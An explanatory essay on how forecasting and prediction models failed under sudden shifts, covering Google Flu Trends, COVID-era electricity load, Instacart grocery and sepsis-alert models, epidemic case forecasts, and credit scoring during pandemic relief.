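According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), Google's engineers attributed the errors to news reports, which had led healthy people to search out of curiosity. Ginsberg's team had warned of this possibility in the original paper. The explanation fits the winter of 2012–13, when influenza was in the news, but it fits the rest of the period less well, because the estimates were too high for two years, including quiet months.

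Critics also pointed out that the revised model had handled news coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and of swine flu in 2009. This is limited evidence that news didn't distort its estimates, because both episodes fell largely within the data to which Google had fitted the model. Only the autumn of 2009 tested it on news coverage outside that data.

A different explanation is that Google had changed the search engine. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone who looked up influenza might now click on a suggested search for treatments, and the model would count two searches instead of one, with no increase in illness. Search activity was used to measure public interest in influenza, but Google kept adjusting the search engine for reasons unrelated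 to public health. It reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

The long run of overestimates began two months after the first change, so the timing fits well, but the second change came too late to explain the start of the run. Searches for influenza treatments, and for how to tell influenza from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. But worried or curious people might make the same searches without prompting. Outsiders could not tell the two causes apart because they did not know which queries the model used or how often users followed a suggestion.

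Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) had better evidence in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. They included members of Google's Flu Trends team and worked with the original search data. They rebuilt Google's method, refitted it before each season to all earlier data, and compared it with an elastic net, a form of regression that gives each query its own weight and sets most weights to zero. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the official figure.

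| Season | Google's method, refitted each year | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 30.8% | 10.6% |
| 2009–10 | 14.4% | 15.1% |
| 2010–11 | 18.0% | 11.3% |
| 2011–12 | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| 2012–13 | 9.5% | 12.1% |

The team traced the errors of 2011–12 to particular queries. Over 21 weeks of large overestimates, the query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, supplied 24.5% of the signal, and "flu symptoms" supplied 17.5%. "Benzonatate", a cough medicine, and "symptoms of pneumonia" also had a large influence. Google's method added all the queries together before fitting, so a surge in any popular one raised the estimate directly. The elastic net gave no weight to the five queries that most influenced Google's method.

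This supports the view that the method included queries only loosely related to influenza. It does not rule out the other explanations, because something must have made people search for "rsv" more often, whether an outbreak of that virus, news coverage or a change to the search page.

The last two rows give some evidence that the search engine changes caused much of the error. The refitted method did badly in 2011–12, the first season after Google began to suggest related searches, and well in 2012–13, once its fitting data included a season with those suggestions. But the method had done almost as badly in 2008–09, before either change, so the evidence from these two seasons is weak.

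The 2012–13 result is more informative about the published estimates, which were far off that winter. The refitted version was subject to the same news coverage and search engine, but its average error was below 10%. The two versions differed in other ways, including their pool of queries, but the comparison suggests that Google could have avoided much of its most publicised failure by refitting the model.

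An irrelevant query does not always make a model less accurate. The team also tested a more flexible model that groups similar queries into clusters, and it had the lowest error of the three in 2012–13, at 9.4%. A cluster that included "nba injury report" had 62% of the influence in this model. Interest in basketball injuries is a good indicator of winter, and influenza came in winter that year, but the same cluster would have been misleading in the spring of 2009.

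### Annual updates that did not happen

In August 2011, the month the long run of overestimates began, Cook and colleagues stated that Google updated its models every year and would continue to do so. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists three revisions to the US model, in 2009, August 2013 and August 2014. The 2009 version therefore produced the estimates for four seasons in a row.

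More frequent updates would probably have helped, but yearly refitting did not fully solve the problem. If searches change in the autumn, a model that gets no new data until the next summer will be wrong all winter. Lampos's rebuilt version had an average error of 33% in 2011–12, and 55% in the weeks around that winter's peak, even though the team had refitted it just before the season.

### Comparison with simple forecasts

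Even an accurate nowcast has little value if a much simpler method is just as good. For influenza, the natural baseline is a forecast based on the CDC's recent figures, which arrive late but are still useful because flu levels usually change gradually from week to week.

A comparison published in 2014 gave these mean absolute errors, which are average misses in either direction:

- Google's estimates: 0.486 percentage points
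- A forecast from earlier CDC figures and the time of year: 0.311
- Both combined, with a correction for Google's recent errors: 0.232

Google's estimates alone were less accurate than the forecast from old official data. But adding them to that forecast cut its error by a quarter, so the searches contained information that was not yet in the official figures.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's percentage will equal the latest one reported. They compared it with all of Google's estimates from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google.

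That comparison used the CDC's final figures, which include late reports. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first release. When the team repeated the test with first releases, where available, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google Flu Trends' was 0.42. The gap was smaller, but the rule was still more accurate. Google's 2009 revision did not change the result, since the model's average error afterward was also 0.38.

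The rule repeats the previous week's figure, so its forecasts lag behind any change. If the true percentages over six weeks are 2, 3, 5, 6, 5 and 3, its forecasts from the second week onward are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 5. They are too low as the percentages rise, too high as they fall, and peak a week late. A health department that wants early notice of an epidemic learns nothing from them beyond what is in the latest report. The rule is therefore a minimum standard for a model to beat, and Google's model did not beat it on average.

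Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the rule's success to its simplicity, which protects it from fitting chance patterns in past data. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but argues that the team has confused simplicity with adaptability. One of the team's results supports this objection. Using the value from the same week a year earlier as the forecast is just as simple, but its error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's. The successful rule uses new information every week, while Google's model kept the same queries and weights for years.

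### Correcting the estimates

Kandula and Shaman think critics judged Google Flu Trends against a goal it was never meant to meet. Ginsberg's team had written that the system was not a replacement for traditional surveillance, so Kandula and Shaman thought it more useful to ask how much it adds to official data. To find out, they built a model that corrected each new Google estimate with the CDC's figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks, using only data that would have been available at the time.

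Suppose Google's estimate for a recent week was 6% and the CDC has since reported 4%. Google now estimates 7.5% for the current week. If its estimates are still too high by the same factor, 1.5, the true figure is about 5%. The real correction used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but it also relied on errors persisting.

Outside the 2012–13 season, the correction reduced the mean squared error, measured against the final official figures, by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. The CDC-based comparison values had a higher error of 0.301. In 2012–13, the correction reduced the error from 5.753 to 0.617, so the typical miss shrank from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.8. The CDC-based values were still more accurate that season, with an error of 0.431.

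Kandula and Shaman then used the corrected estimates to forecast influenza one to four weeks ahead. Adding them to official data lowered the mean squared error from 0.761 to 0.605 overall, and lowered it in all but two regions. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) had also found that Google's estimates improved on past official figures when the researchers kept updating the relation between the two. Mean absolute error fell by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data they used for each update.

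This is a fair defence of search data but a weaker one of Google's service. The public website displayed the uncorrected estimates, and few users would have known how to adjust them. According to Kandula and Shaman, Google's last revision, in 2014, was not markedly better than the earlier ones.

### The end of the service and its successors

The last public estimates are for the week of 9 August 2015. Google gave no reason for ending the service. In place of the estimates, it opened its search data to researchers, which let them build and check their own models.

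The best-known successor is ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data"). *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (2019) describes the method and applies it to eight Latin American countries. Each week, ARGO refits a regression to the most recent 104 weeks of data. Its inputs include search volumes and both recent and seasonal influenza figures. A query that stops tracking influenza loses weight as new official figures arrive, and a sudden burst of searching has less effect because the estimate also uses past influenza levels. In tests on US data, ARGO was more accurate than every earlier model based on Google searches, including the last version of Flu Trends.

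Refitting ARGO on only two years of data leaves little evidence for distinguishing a real link between a search term and influenza from a seasonal coincidence, because those years contain only two influenza seasons. Like any method that learns from official figures, ARGO also cannot adjust to a change in search behaviour until those figures arrive.

*Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (2021) extends the approach to individual US states. It uses Google Trends, which publicly reports a search term's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100. The values come from a sample of searches, and Google records a zero when there are too few, which is a bigger problem in small states. Kandula and Shaman had found that the original Flu Trends estimates were generally less accurate for states than for regions, and worst in states with small and medium populations.

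The link between searches and influenza broke again in early 2020. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (2022) predicted the volume of influenza searches from earlier years and compared it with the actual volume. The correlation between the two was 0.63 over the year from January 2020 but −0.20 in the first quarter, which contained all six weeks in which searches fell outside the predicted range. As in 2009, a fairly high correlation over the whole period obscured a failure at the start of a pandemic. The study did not test an influenza model, but any model fitted to earlier winters would have received very unusual inputs in those six weeks.

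### Warnings visible beforehand

Google's paper, which appeared online in November 2008, contained the first warnings. It showed that "high school basketball" and "oscar nominations" had ranked close to the chosen queries, and that all the data came from ordinary influenza seasons. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how people would search during a pandemic.

Google never published the list of 45 queries, so only people inside the company could check them. This omission was obvious from the start, and in 2013 Olson and colleagues still complained that the secrecy made it difficult to work out why the model had failed.

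On 21 March 2009, before the pandemic, *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009) showed that a simple forecast from the CDC's two latest weekly figures predicted the current flu level slightly better than Google's search data did. Goel noted that nobody seemed to have asked how the search method compared with conventional ones. In another early evaluation, Doornik also found that no one had yet examined the forecasts in depth.

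Goel, Hofman and colleagues then brought the comparison into the scientific literature in *Predicting consumer behavior with Web search* (2010). Google's estimates were not much more accurate than a simple projection from two-week-old official data. A post on Goel's blog, *What Can Search Predict?*, explains why a high score can mean little. A forecaster in Cold Bay, Alaska, can be right 97% of the time by always predicting clouds, because the town has only ten sunny days a year.

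Before the long run of overestimates began, *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, April 2011) compared Google's estimates with laboratory tests for the virus. Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the test results, while the CDC's reports of influenza-like illness had a correlation of 0.85. Most of the outlying weeks came from the 2003–04 influenza season, which was early and severe and had been in Google's data from the beginning. This suggested that unusual seasons could disturb the relation between searches and infections.

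The clearest warning came while the model was in use. From the autumn of 2011, if Google's estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next. Google and the CDC both published their figures, so anyone could have compared them after a delay of a week or two. Local health officials had already noticed in the spring of 2009 that the estimates did not match their own data. The later overestimates did not become widely known until February 2013, about a year and a half after they began.

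## Demand forecasts and hospital alerts in the first months of COVID-19

In March 2020, forecasters saw their errors jump within days of the first lockdowns, whereas the errors of Google Flu Trends had been slow to attract attention. Forecasts of French electricity use, normally off by about 1%, were off by about 5%. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, could no longer reliably predict which products its workers would find on the shelves. At 24 American hospitals, the Epic Sepsis Model produced 43% more alerts even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients.

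### What a sudden change does to a forecast

Some inputs fall far outside the range of the training data. Instacart's order volume was 500% higher than a year earlier. A model fitted to past volumes has no data at that level, so it can only extend the old pattern or repeat the most extreme outcome in its data.

Other inputs stay within their normal range but no longer predict the same demand. Demand models capture people's routines with calendar variables, such as the day of the week, and lag variables, which are earlier values of demand. Suppose electricity load is usually 50 gigawatts (GW) on Sunday and 60 GW on Monday, so a simple model multiplies Sunday's load by 1.2. During a lockdown, the load is 48 GW on Sunday and only 50 GW on Monday because offices stay closed. The model predicts 57.6 GW for Monday, which is 15% too high. Checking the inputs would not have revealed the problem,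 because 48 GW is an ordinary load for a Sunday. The relation between Sunday's load and Monday's has changed, which is called concept shift.

### Electricity load in France

Grids can store little electricity, so operators use load forecasts to decide which power plants will run. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, researchers at the French electricity company EDF, tested the type of model that EDF relied on most. It is a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects:

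load = day-type effect + b × yesterday's load + c × last week's load + curves for temperature, time of year and long-term trend + error

The weight b differs for each day of the week. The team fitted one such model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual load.

| Method | Before lockdown (from September 2019) | 16 March–15 April 2020 | 16 April–7 June 2020 |
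|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Standard model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model kept overestimating demand even though it received the latest loads every day, because the weights it applied to them were out of date.

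A Kalman filter updates the weights after every observation. In the simplest case, with a single adjustable level, the rule is

new level = old level + K × (actual load − predicted load), where K = P / (P + σ²)

P is the uncertainty about the level and σ² is the variance of ordinary noise. If the forecast is 60 GW and the actual load is 50 GW, a filter with K = 0.1 lowers the level to 59, while one with K = 0.8 lowers it to 52. A small K works well in normal times because most errors are noise. For the version with a break, the researchers made the uncertainty very large on the day the lockdown began, so the filter adjusted quickly to the next few errors. They had to supply the date, which was easy because the government had announced it.

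Fine-tuning starts from the old model and adjusts all its weights in small steps to fit recent data. Only the weights on past loads changed much. The weight on the previous day's load fell sharply for Mondays, because people were no longer returning to work after the weekend. It rose for Saturdays, because Friday's load was now much closer to Saturday's.

On its own, the Saturday rule was less accurate than the standard model, but it improved the combination. Most of the other forecasts were too high, and a weighted average can never be lower than the lowest forecast in it. If the actual load is 50 GW and two models predict 54 and 57 GW, no weighted average of the two can equal 50 GW. Adding a forecast of 46 GW makes that possible. In the first month, including the Saturday rule reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

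None of these updates can help on the first day of a lockdown, so the team took the changes in the weights of a model for Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, and applied them to the French model. Over the first two days, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse because consumption recovered faster in Italy than in France. From mid-April, the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, about twice that of the unadjusted model.

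By late spring, the combination was almost as accurate as it had been before the lockdown. However, the test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because every method used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

A newer type of model also failed at first. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) tested TabICL, a foundation model for tables of data, on daily French electricity load. Although it could use all the data up to the previous day, its typical error rose from 670 megawatts before the lockdown to 2,944 during it. Adding an index of government restrictions to its inputs reduced the lockdown error to 1,133 megawatts, because the index reflected a change in conditions that was not yet clear from past loads.

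Their own method reached 1,086 megawatts without the index or any lockdown dates. It runs several corrections, each with a different memory for past errors, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The best memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, about 44 days during it, and more than 3,000 days afterwards. A forecaster who had chosen a single length from pre-pandemic data would have adapted too slowly to the lockdown.

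### The cost on American grids

The errors were smaller in the eastern United States, where PJM runs the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. Brewer (2020), in an article for the International Association for Energy Economics, compared PJM's demand with that of earlier hours with similar weather and estimated that it had fallen by 10.6%. The average error of the day-ahead forecast rose to about 3% in March 2020, the fourth-highest monthly percentage error in six years. When the error was measured as an amount of electricity, March ranked only 23rd of 76 months because demand is low in spring.

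Overestimating demand mainly costs money, since operators pay plants to be ready even if they are not needed, while underestimating it can threaten the supply. Tomich (2020), in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*, reported that neither PJM nor MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, had seen any effect on reliability by mid-April. MISO was more worried about the recovery, when a model that had adapted to low demand might underestimate it.

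### Grocery availability at Instacart

Instacart's customers order from local stores, and its workers, called shoppers, collect the items from the shelves. The company usually has no exact count of a store's stock, so a model estimates the chance that a shopper will find each item. Instacart trains the model on shoppers' reports of what they found.

In March 2020, customers stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitiser and staple foods, but Instacart's model still relied on data from weeks when those products had been easy to find. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's measure of the model's performance fell from 93% to 61%. In the company's own account, *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, Instacart's chief technology officer reported a similar drop of nearly 30% in the ordered items that shoppers found.

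These figures seem to measure how often shoppers found what customers had ordered, though they are often read as the accuracy of Instacart's model. That rate would fall in a shortage even if every probability the model predicted were correct, provided customers kept ordering scarce items. Instacart later acknowledged a growing gap between predicted and actual availability, so the model did get worse, but the company published no figure showing how much of the drop was due to the model.

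Instacart shortened the period of data behind its predictions from 30 days to a week, and sometimes to three days. A shorter period gives fresher data but less of it, and three days may contain hardly any reports on a product that few people buy. Instacart also began updating its predictions every hour instead of every two or three hours. By June, the measure had recovered to about 85%, still below its old level. Better predictions were probably only part of the reason, because Instacart also began hiding out-of-stock items and enforcing stores' purchase limits, and panic buying may have eased.

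The company later added a faster remedy. Customers can order an item only if its estimated probability of being in stock is above an adjustable threshold. During a shortage, staff can raise the threshold for one chain or product category without retraining a model. A higher threshold hides more products, including some that are in stock, but customers receive more of what they order.

### The rise in sepsis alerts

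Hospitals faced a different problem because their patients and the disease changed at the same time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems, including the University of Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
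|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35%, mainly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. People awaiting such operations are usually less ill than others, so their absence alone would raise the share of patients with an alert. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from higher scores among the patients who were in hospital.

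Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues called the alerts spurious. They wrote that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make concept shift the cause of the surge. A hospital patient's fever had often been a sign of bacterial infection before 2020, but during the first wave it was often a sign of COVID-19.

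The study of the 24 hospitals is more cautious. It did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and it reports that the remaining patients were sicker on average. More than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, and many of the high scores may therefore have been correct. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote both papers and chaired the Michigan committee that oversees such models, gave sicker patients and dataset shift as two possible reasons for the spike in alerts.

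Alert counts alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Researchers would need to know what share of alerts were followed by sepsis before and during the surge, and that share would depend on how they defined sepsis. A COVID-19 patient with failing organs can meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, which do not require a bacterial infection, so an alert could be correct by that standard and still prompt antibiotics that do nothing against a virus. The published evidence therefore does not justify calling the alerts "spurious." The pause was defensible either way, because nurses who cannot respond to every alert may miss the useful ones, and the model had been a weak predictor at Michigan before the pandemic.

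### Forecasts of the epidemic itself

Models of COVID-19 cases had almost no prior track record. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a joint project of universities, companies and the CDC, began collecting case forecasts in July 2020. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) compared these forecasts with a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count and adds a margin based on past changes. They used a score that rewards forecast ranges for being narrow and for containing the actual count. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole.

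The forecasts were worst while cases were rising or falling quickly, when they would have been most useful. Most teams predicted too few cases on the way up and too many on the way down. The baseline model predicts no change, so it was wrong in those phases too, but it scored better than most teams because its prediction ranges were wider. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common for weeks when cases peaked. Only three of the 26 models evaluated assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

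During the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell within ranges meant to contain 95% of them. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reported similar results, with most models struggling to beat a baseline for cases in autumn 2020 as governments kept changing restrictions.

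Deaths were easier to predict than cases because they follow reported cases by some weeks, while case forecasters had no comparably reliable early signal. The Hub's combined forecast of deaths beat the baseline in every location, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*.

### Warnings visible beforehand

Anyone who looked at the models' inputs could see that the forecasts depended on routine, though nobody could have predicted the date of the lockdowns from a model's past errors. T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day* lists PJM's inputs as weather, season, holidays, day of the week, time of day and historical patterns. Forecasters also knew that routines are sometimes disrupted, since PJM's team had found that different algorithms worked better on holidays and in extreme weather.

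More specific warnings came shortly before the errors. EDF could watch Italian electricity demand fall from 9 March, a week before its own forecasts failed. Hospitals knew that their patient mix would change because they had cancelled operations. Anyone counting alerts could also have seen the share of patients with an alert reach 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case.

Some operators had a fallback. EDF's experts corrected the forecasts by hand, and Michigan had a committee that could switch off a model. American grid forecasters tried treating weekdays as weekends, holidays or snow days, though some told Tomich that no past situation matched well. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) found that adding weekend data from before the stay-at-home orders to the training set made forecasts more accurate when the pandemic hit. New York's grid operator had a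 separate "COVID model" by June 2020 and compared its errors with those of the regular one, as Alonge and Edelson (2020) show in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*. French forecasters needed a fallback again less than three years later, when the energy crisis of winter 2022–23 caused what *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) treats as another structural break in demand.

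## Credit models when pandemic relief hid the risk of default

Electricity forecasters knew within a day that their models were wrong, but lenders wait much longer to find out because most borrowers who eventually default make payments for months first. During the pandemic, lenders' models first overestimated defaults and then underestimated them. In 2020, models that tied losses to unemployment predicted a surge in defaults that did not happen. Relief measures then made many people's credit records look better than their finances, and loans made in 2021 and 2022 went bad more often than lenders had expected.

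### How lenders estimate default

A credit score summarizes a person's borrowing record in one number. The FICO score, which most large US lenders use, runs from 300 to 850 and depends on factors such as missed payments and how much of their credit limits people use, but not on income. The score only ranks borrowers, so lenders estimate the probability of default from how often people with the same score defaulted in the past.

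Loan-loss models add the state of the economy. For each group of loans, a bank estimates

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost after a default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, expects 3% of it to default, and loses 60% of each defaulted balance. Its expected loss is $1.8 million. In its model, each percentage point of unemployment adds 0.1 to the log-odds of default. If unemployment rises from 4% to 14%, the odds are multiplied by e, or about 2.7. The predicted default probability rises to 7.8% and the expected loss to $4.7 million. The bank sets aside the extra $2.9 million as a provision for expected losses, which it deducts from its profits.

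### Rising unemployment and falling defaults

US unemployment rose from below 4% to above 14% between February and April 2020. Banks made large provisions for loan losses that year and released part of them in 2021 because the losses had not appeared. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that delinquency, the share of debt on which payments are late, fell to all-time lows for credit cards and car loans. The government had sent households money, and lenders had let borrowers defer payments. *Delinquency Rates and the “Missing Originations” in the Auto Loan Market* (Bord and Nathe, 2022) adds that lenders made fewer new loans to the riskiest borrowers.

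This was a concept shift, because the same unemployment rate now led to far fewer defaults. No earlier recession had combined such high unemployment with such generous support. The provisions themselves are harder to call a mistake, because they covered losses over several years and nobody knew in spring 2020 how long the support would last.

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held around 88% of UK bank assets, about how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Only about nine of them (35%) reported worse model performance, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey also covered every use of machine learning, including the detection of money laundering, and did not measure how much accuracy the models had lost, so it is weak evidence about credit models in particular.

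### What a clean record meant during relief

The CARES Act, the relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, required lenders that agreed to defer payments on an up-to-date account to keep reporting it to the credit bureaus as current. The government also paused payments on federal student loans and marked delinquent ones as current.

An invented example shows how payment relief makes a good record weaker evidence that a borrower is safe. Of 1,000 borrowers, 900 are secure and have a 1% chance of default in the year after relief ends. The other 100 are fragile and have a 20% chance. In an ordinary year, half of the fragile borrowers miss a payment and none of the secure ones do. With relief, those 50 borrowers defer their payments instead, and nobody is reported late.

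| | Ordinary year | Year with relief |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers reported late | 50 | 0 |
| Borrowers with a clean record | 950 | 1,000 |
| Later defaults among those with a clean record | 19 | 29 |
| Default rate with a clean record | 2.0% | 2.9% |

A lender that relies on the old rate expects 20 defaults among the 1,000 borrowers with clean records but gets 29. The group with clean records now includes the 50 people who would have missed a payment, although no borrower has become riskier. This is also concept shift, and this time the model's predictions are too low.

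Real scores moved as in the example. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) follows people who had fallen behind on student loans in 2019 but had not defaulted. Their median score rose from 501 to 575 during 2020. Most were still subprime, the riskiest category, which in this data means a score below 620.

The change was smaller across all consumers. The average FICO score rose from 706 in October 2019 (FICO, 2026) to a peak of 718 in April 2023 (AFSA, *FICO Data*, 2026). Part of this rise was real, since many people used relief money to pay down their credit cards, although some later ran the balances up again.

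FICO also ranks five types of debt by how reliably people pay them. Student loans came last in 2015–2017, second in 2020–2022 and last again in 2023–2025. They rose temporarily because the records contained no missed payments on federal student loans, not because borrowers had become more willing to repay them.

### Loans made in 2021 and 2022

Delinquency on credit cards and car loans began to rise in the second half of 2021 and was back at or above its pre-pandemic level by early 2023. The most direct evidence that scores had understated risk comes from the credit bureau TransUnion, which studied people who took out loans in the third quarter of 2021 after a recent rise in their scores. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* reports that these borrowers fell behind on personal loans and credit cards about as often as pre-pandemic borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the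 difference was 10 points.

Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores*, found a similar pattern in a national sample of credit records. They followed people whose scores rose from below 600 to above it over two years. The gap in card delinquency between this group and the whole population was wider after the pandemic than before it. They call this evidence suggestive, and it does not separate the effect of relief from other differences between people whose scores rose before the pandemic and those whose scores rose during it.

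The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, also blames the losses on lenders taking more risk. Its *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* reports that delinquency rose more on cards issued from 2021 to 2023 than on older cards. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, quotes a New York Fed economist who says that a growing share of new cards went to people with lower incomes and lower scores. Inflated scores cannot explain that lending, because lenders could see that these borrowers' scores were low.

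Economists at the Federal Reserve (2024) attribute most of the increase in car loan delinquency to larger loans, which buyers needed because car prices had jumped. Monthly payments rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023. A credit score describes borrowers before they take on the new payment, so it would not have reflected the higher payments even if every record had been accurate.

Rising scores also distorted the delinquency statistics that lenders and journalists watched. Suppose half of a group of subprime borrowers each have a 20% chance of falling behind on payments and the other half each have an 8% chance, so the group's expected rate is 14%. If the safer half move into a higher score category, the expected rate among those left rises to 20%, although nobody's risk has changed. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, estimated the size of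 this effect by grouping borrowers according to their scores from the end of 2019 instead of their recent ones.

| Delinquency rate, third quarter of 2023 | Car loans, recent scores | Car loans, 2019 scores | Cards, recent scores | Cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Near prime (620–719) | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Prime (720 and above) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
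| All borrowers | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Much of the rise in subprime delinquency therefore came from the departure of safer borrowers. If the people who moved up had been much riskier than their new scores implied, the near-prime delinquency rate should be clearly higher when borrowers are grouped by recent scores instead of 2019 scores. It is clearly higher for cards, but barely higher for car loans. Recent scores also separate the three groups more sharply than the 2019 scores do. This is partly because a four-year-old score is out of date, but it suggests that scores updated during the pandemic were still very useful for identifying risky borrowers.

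### Ranking and level at Upstart

A model can rank borrowers well and still get the number of defaults wrong. For example, a model might predict default probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10% for three borrowers. If the end of relief doubles everyone's odds of default, the true probabilities become 3.9%, 9.5% and 18.2%. The ranking is still right, but a lender that based its interest rates on the old probabilities may lose money on all three loans.

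The best-known case is Upstart, an American company that uses a machine-learning model to assess applicants for personal loans. Banks make the loans and keep some of them, and institutional investors buy many of the riskier ones. In August 2022, Upstart's chief executive defended the model in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), using the results of almost two million loans made from 2018 to 2021. Default rates rose steadily from Upstart's safest grade to its riskiest, and within each grade they differed little between people with high and low FICO scores. Girouard concluded that the model separated borrowers by risk five times as precisely as FICO.

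That comparison favours Upstart because it covers only loans made through its platform. Applicants with low FICO scores would usually have needed other strengths that the model took into account to get a loan, so FICO was bound to look less useful among approved borrowers. The steady rise across Upstart's own grades is better evidence that its ranking held up.

The level of defaults was less predictable. Girouard wrote that stimulus had caused a large fall in defaults in 2020 and that its end had caused a large increase from late 2021. He called it unrealistic to expect Upstart's model to predict major policy changes reliably. For institutional investors, Upstart expected 12 quarterly groups of loans to beat their targets and five to miss them. Someone who had invested equally in every quarter's loans across the platform could expect 9.8% a year before costs, against a target of about 8%.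 But investors who had bought only the weak quarters had no earlier gains to offset their losses.

The rating agency Morningstar DBRS later reported that losses on three bundles of Upstart loans sold in 2021 were running above its own initial forecast, so outside analysts had underestimated the losses too. The bundles still had enough protection against losses to support their ratings.

Claims that ranking held up often rest on a fairly weak test of whether default rates still rise as scores fall. In the earlier example, suppose relief reaches 40 of the 50 late borrowers and lenders report the other ten. Those ten still default at 20%, against 2.7% for people with clean records, so the order is correct. But the late mark now identifies only two of the 29 future defaulters instead of ten, and the AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.53. Relief that hides only some missed payments can therefore reduce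 a model's ability to rank borrowers, as well as the accuracy of its predicted default rates, even while the groups stay in the right order.

### Adjustments and their costs

The quickest remedy is a manual overlay, in which a bank's experts add to or subtract from the model's estimate. If the model predicts $4.7 million of losses and the experts think deferrals will prevent a third of them, they lower the estimate to about $3.1 million. An overlay can account for a new law the day after it passes. But it relies on judgement about an unprecedented situation, so nobody can test it on past data. It can also count the same risk twice if the model later reflects the change.

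Training on a shorter and more recent period helped with grocery forecasts, but it is riskier for loans. In 2021, the most recent data came from the period of relief, when few people defaulted. A model fitted only to those months would have underestimated the risk of default. Excluding those months avoids this problem but means training on older data.

Lenders can also adjust the predicted level of defaults to the economy without changing how the model ranks borrowers. In a letter to shareholders, Upstart describes ranking borrowers and adjusting quickly to the economy as the two capabilities that AI lending requires. By August 2022 it had set its model to assume a slowing economy and rising unemployment for two years. A lender that is this cautious rejects some people who would have repaid, or charges them more. Upstart expected its revenue to fall by 25% in the next quarter, but attributed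 this mainly to lenders and investors becoming more afraid of losses.

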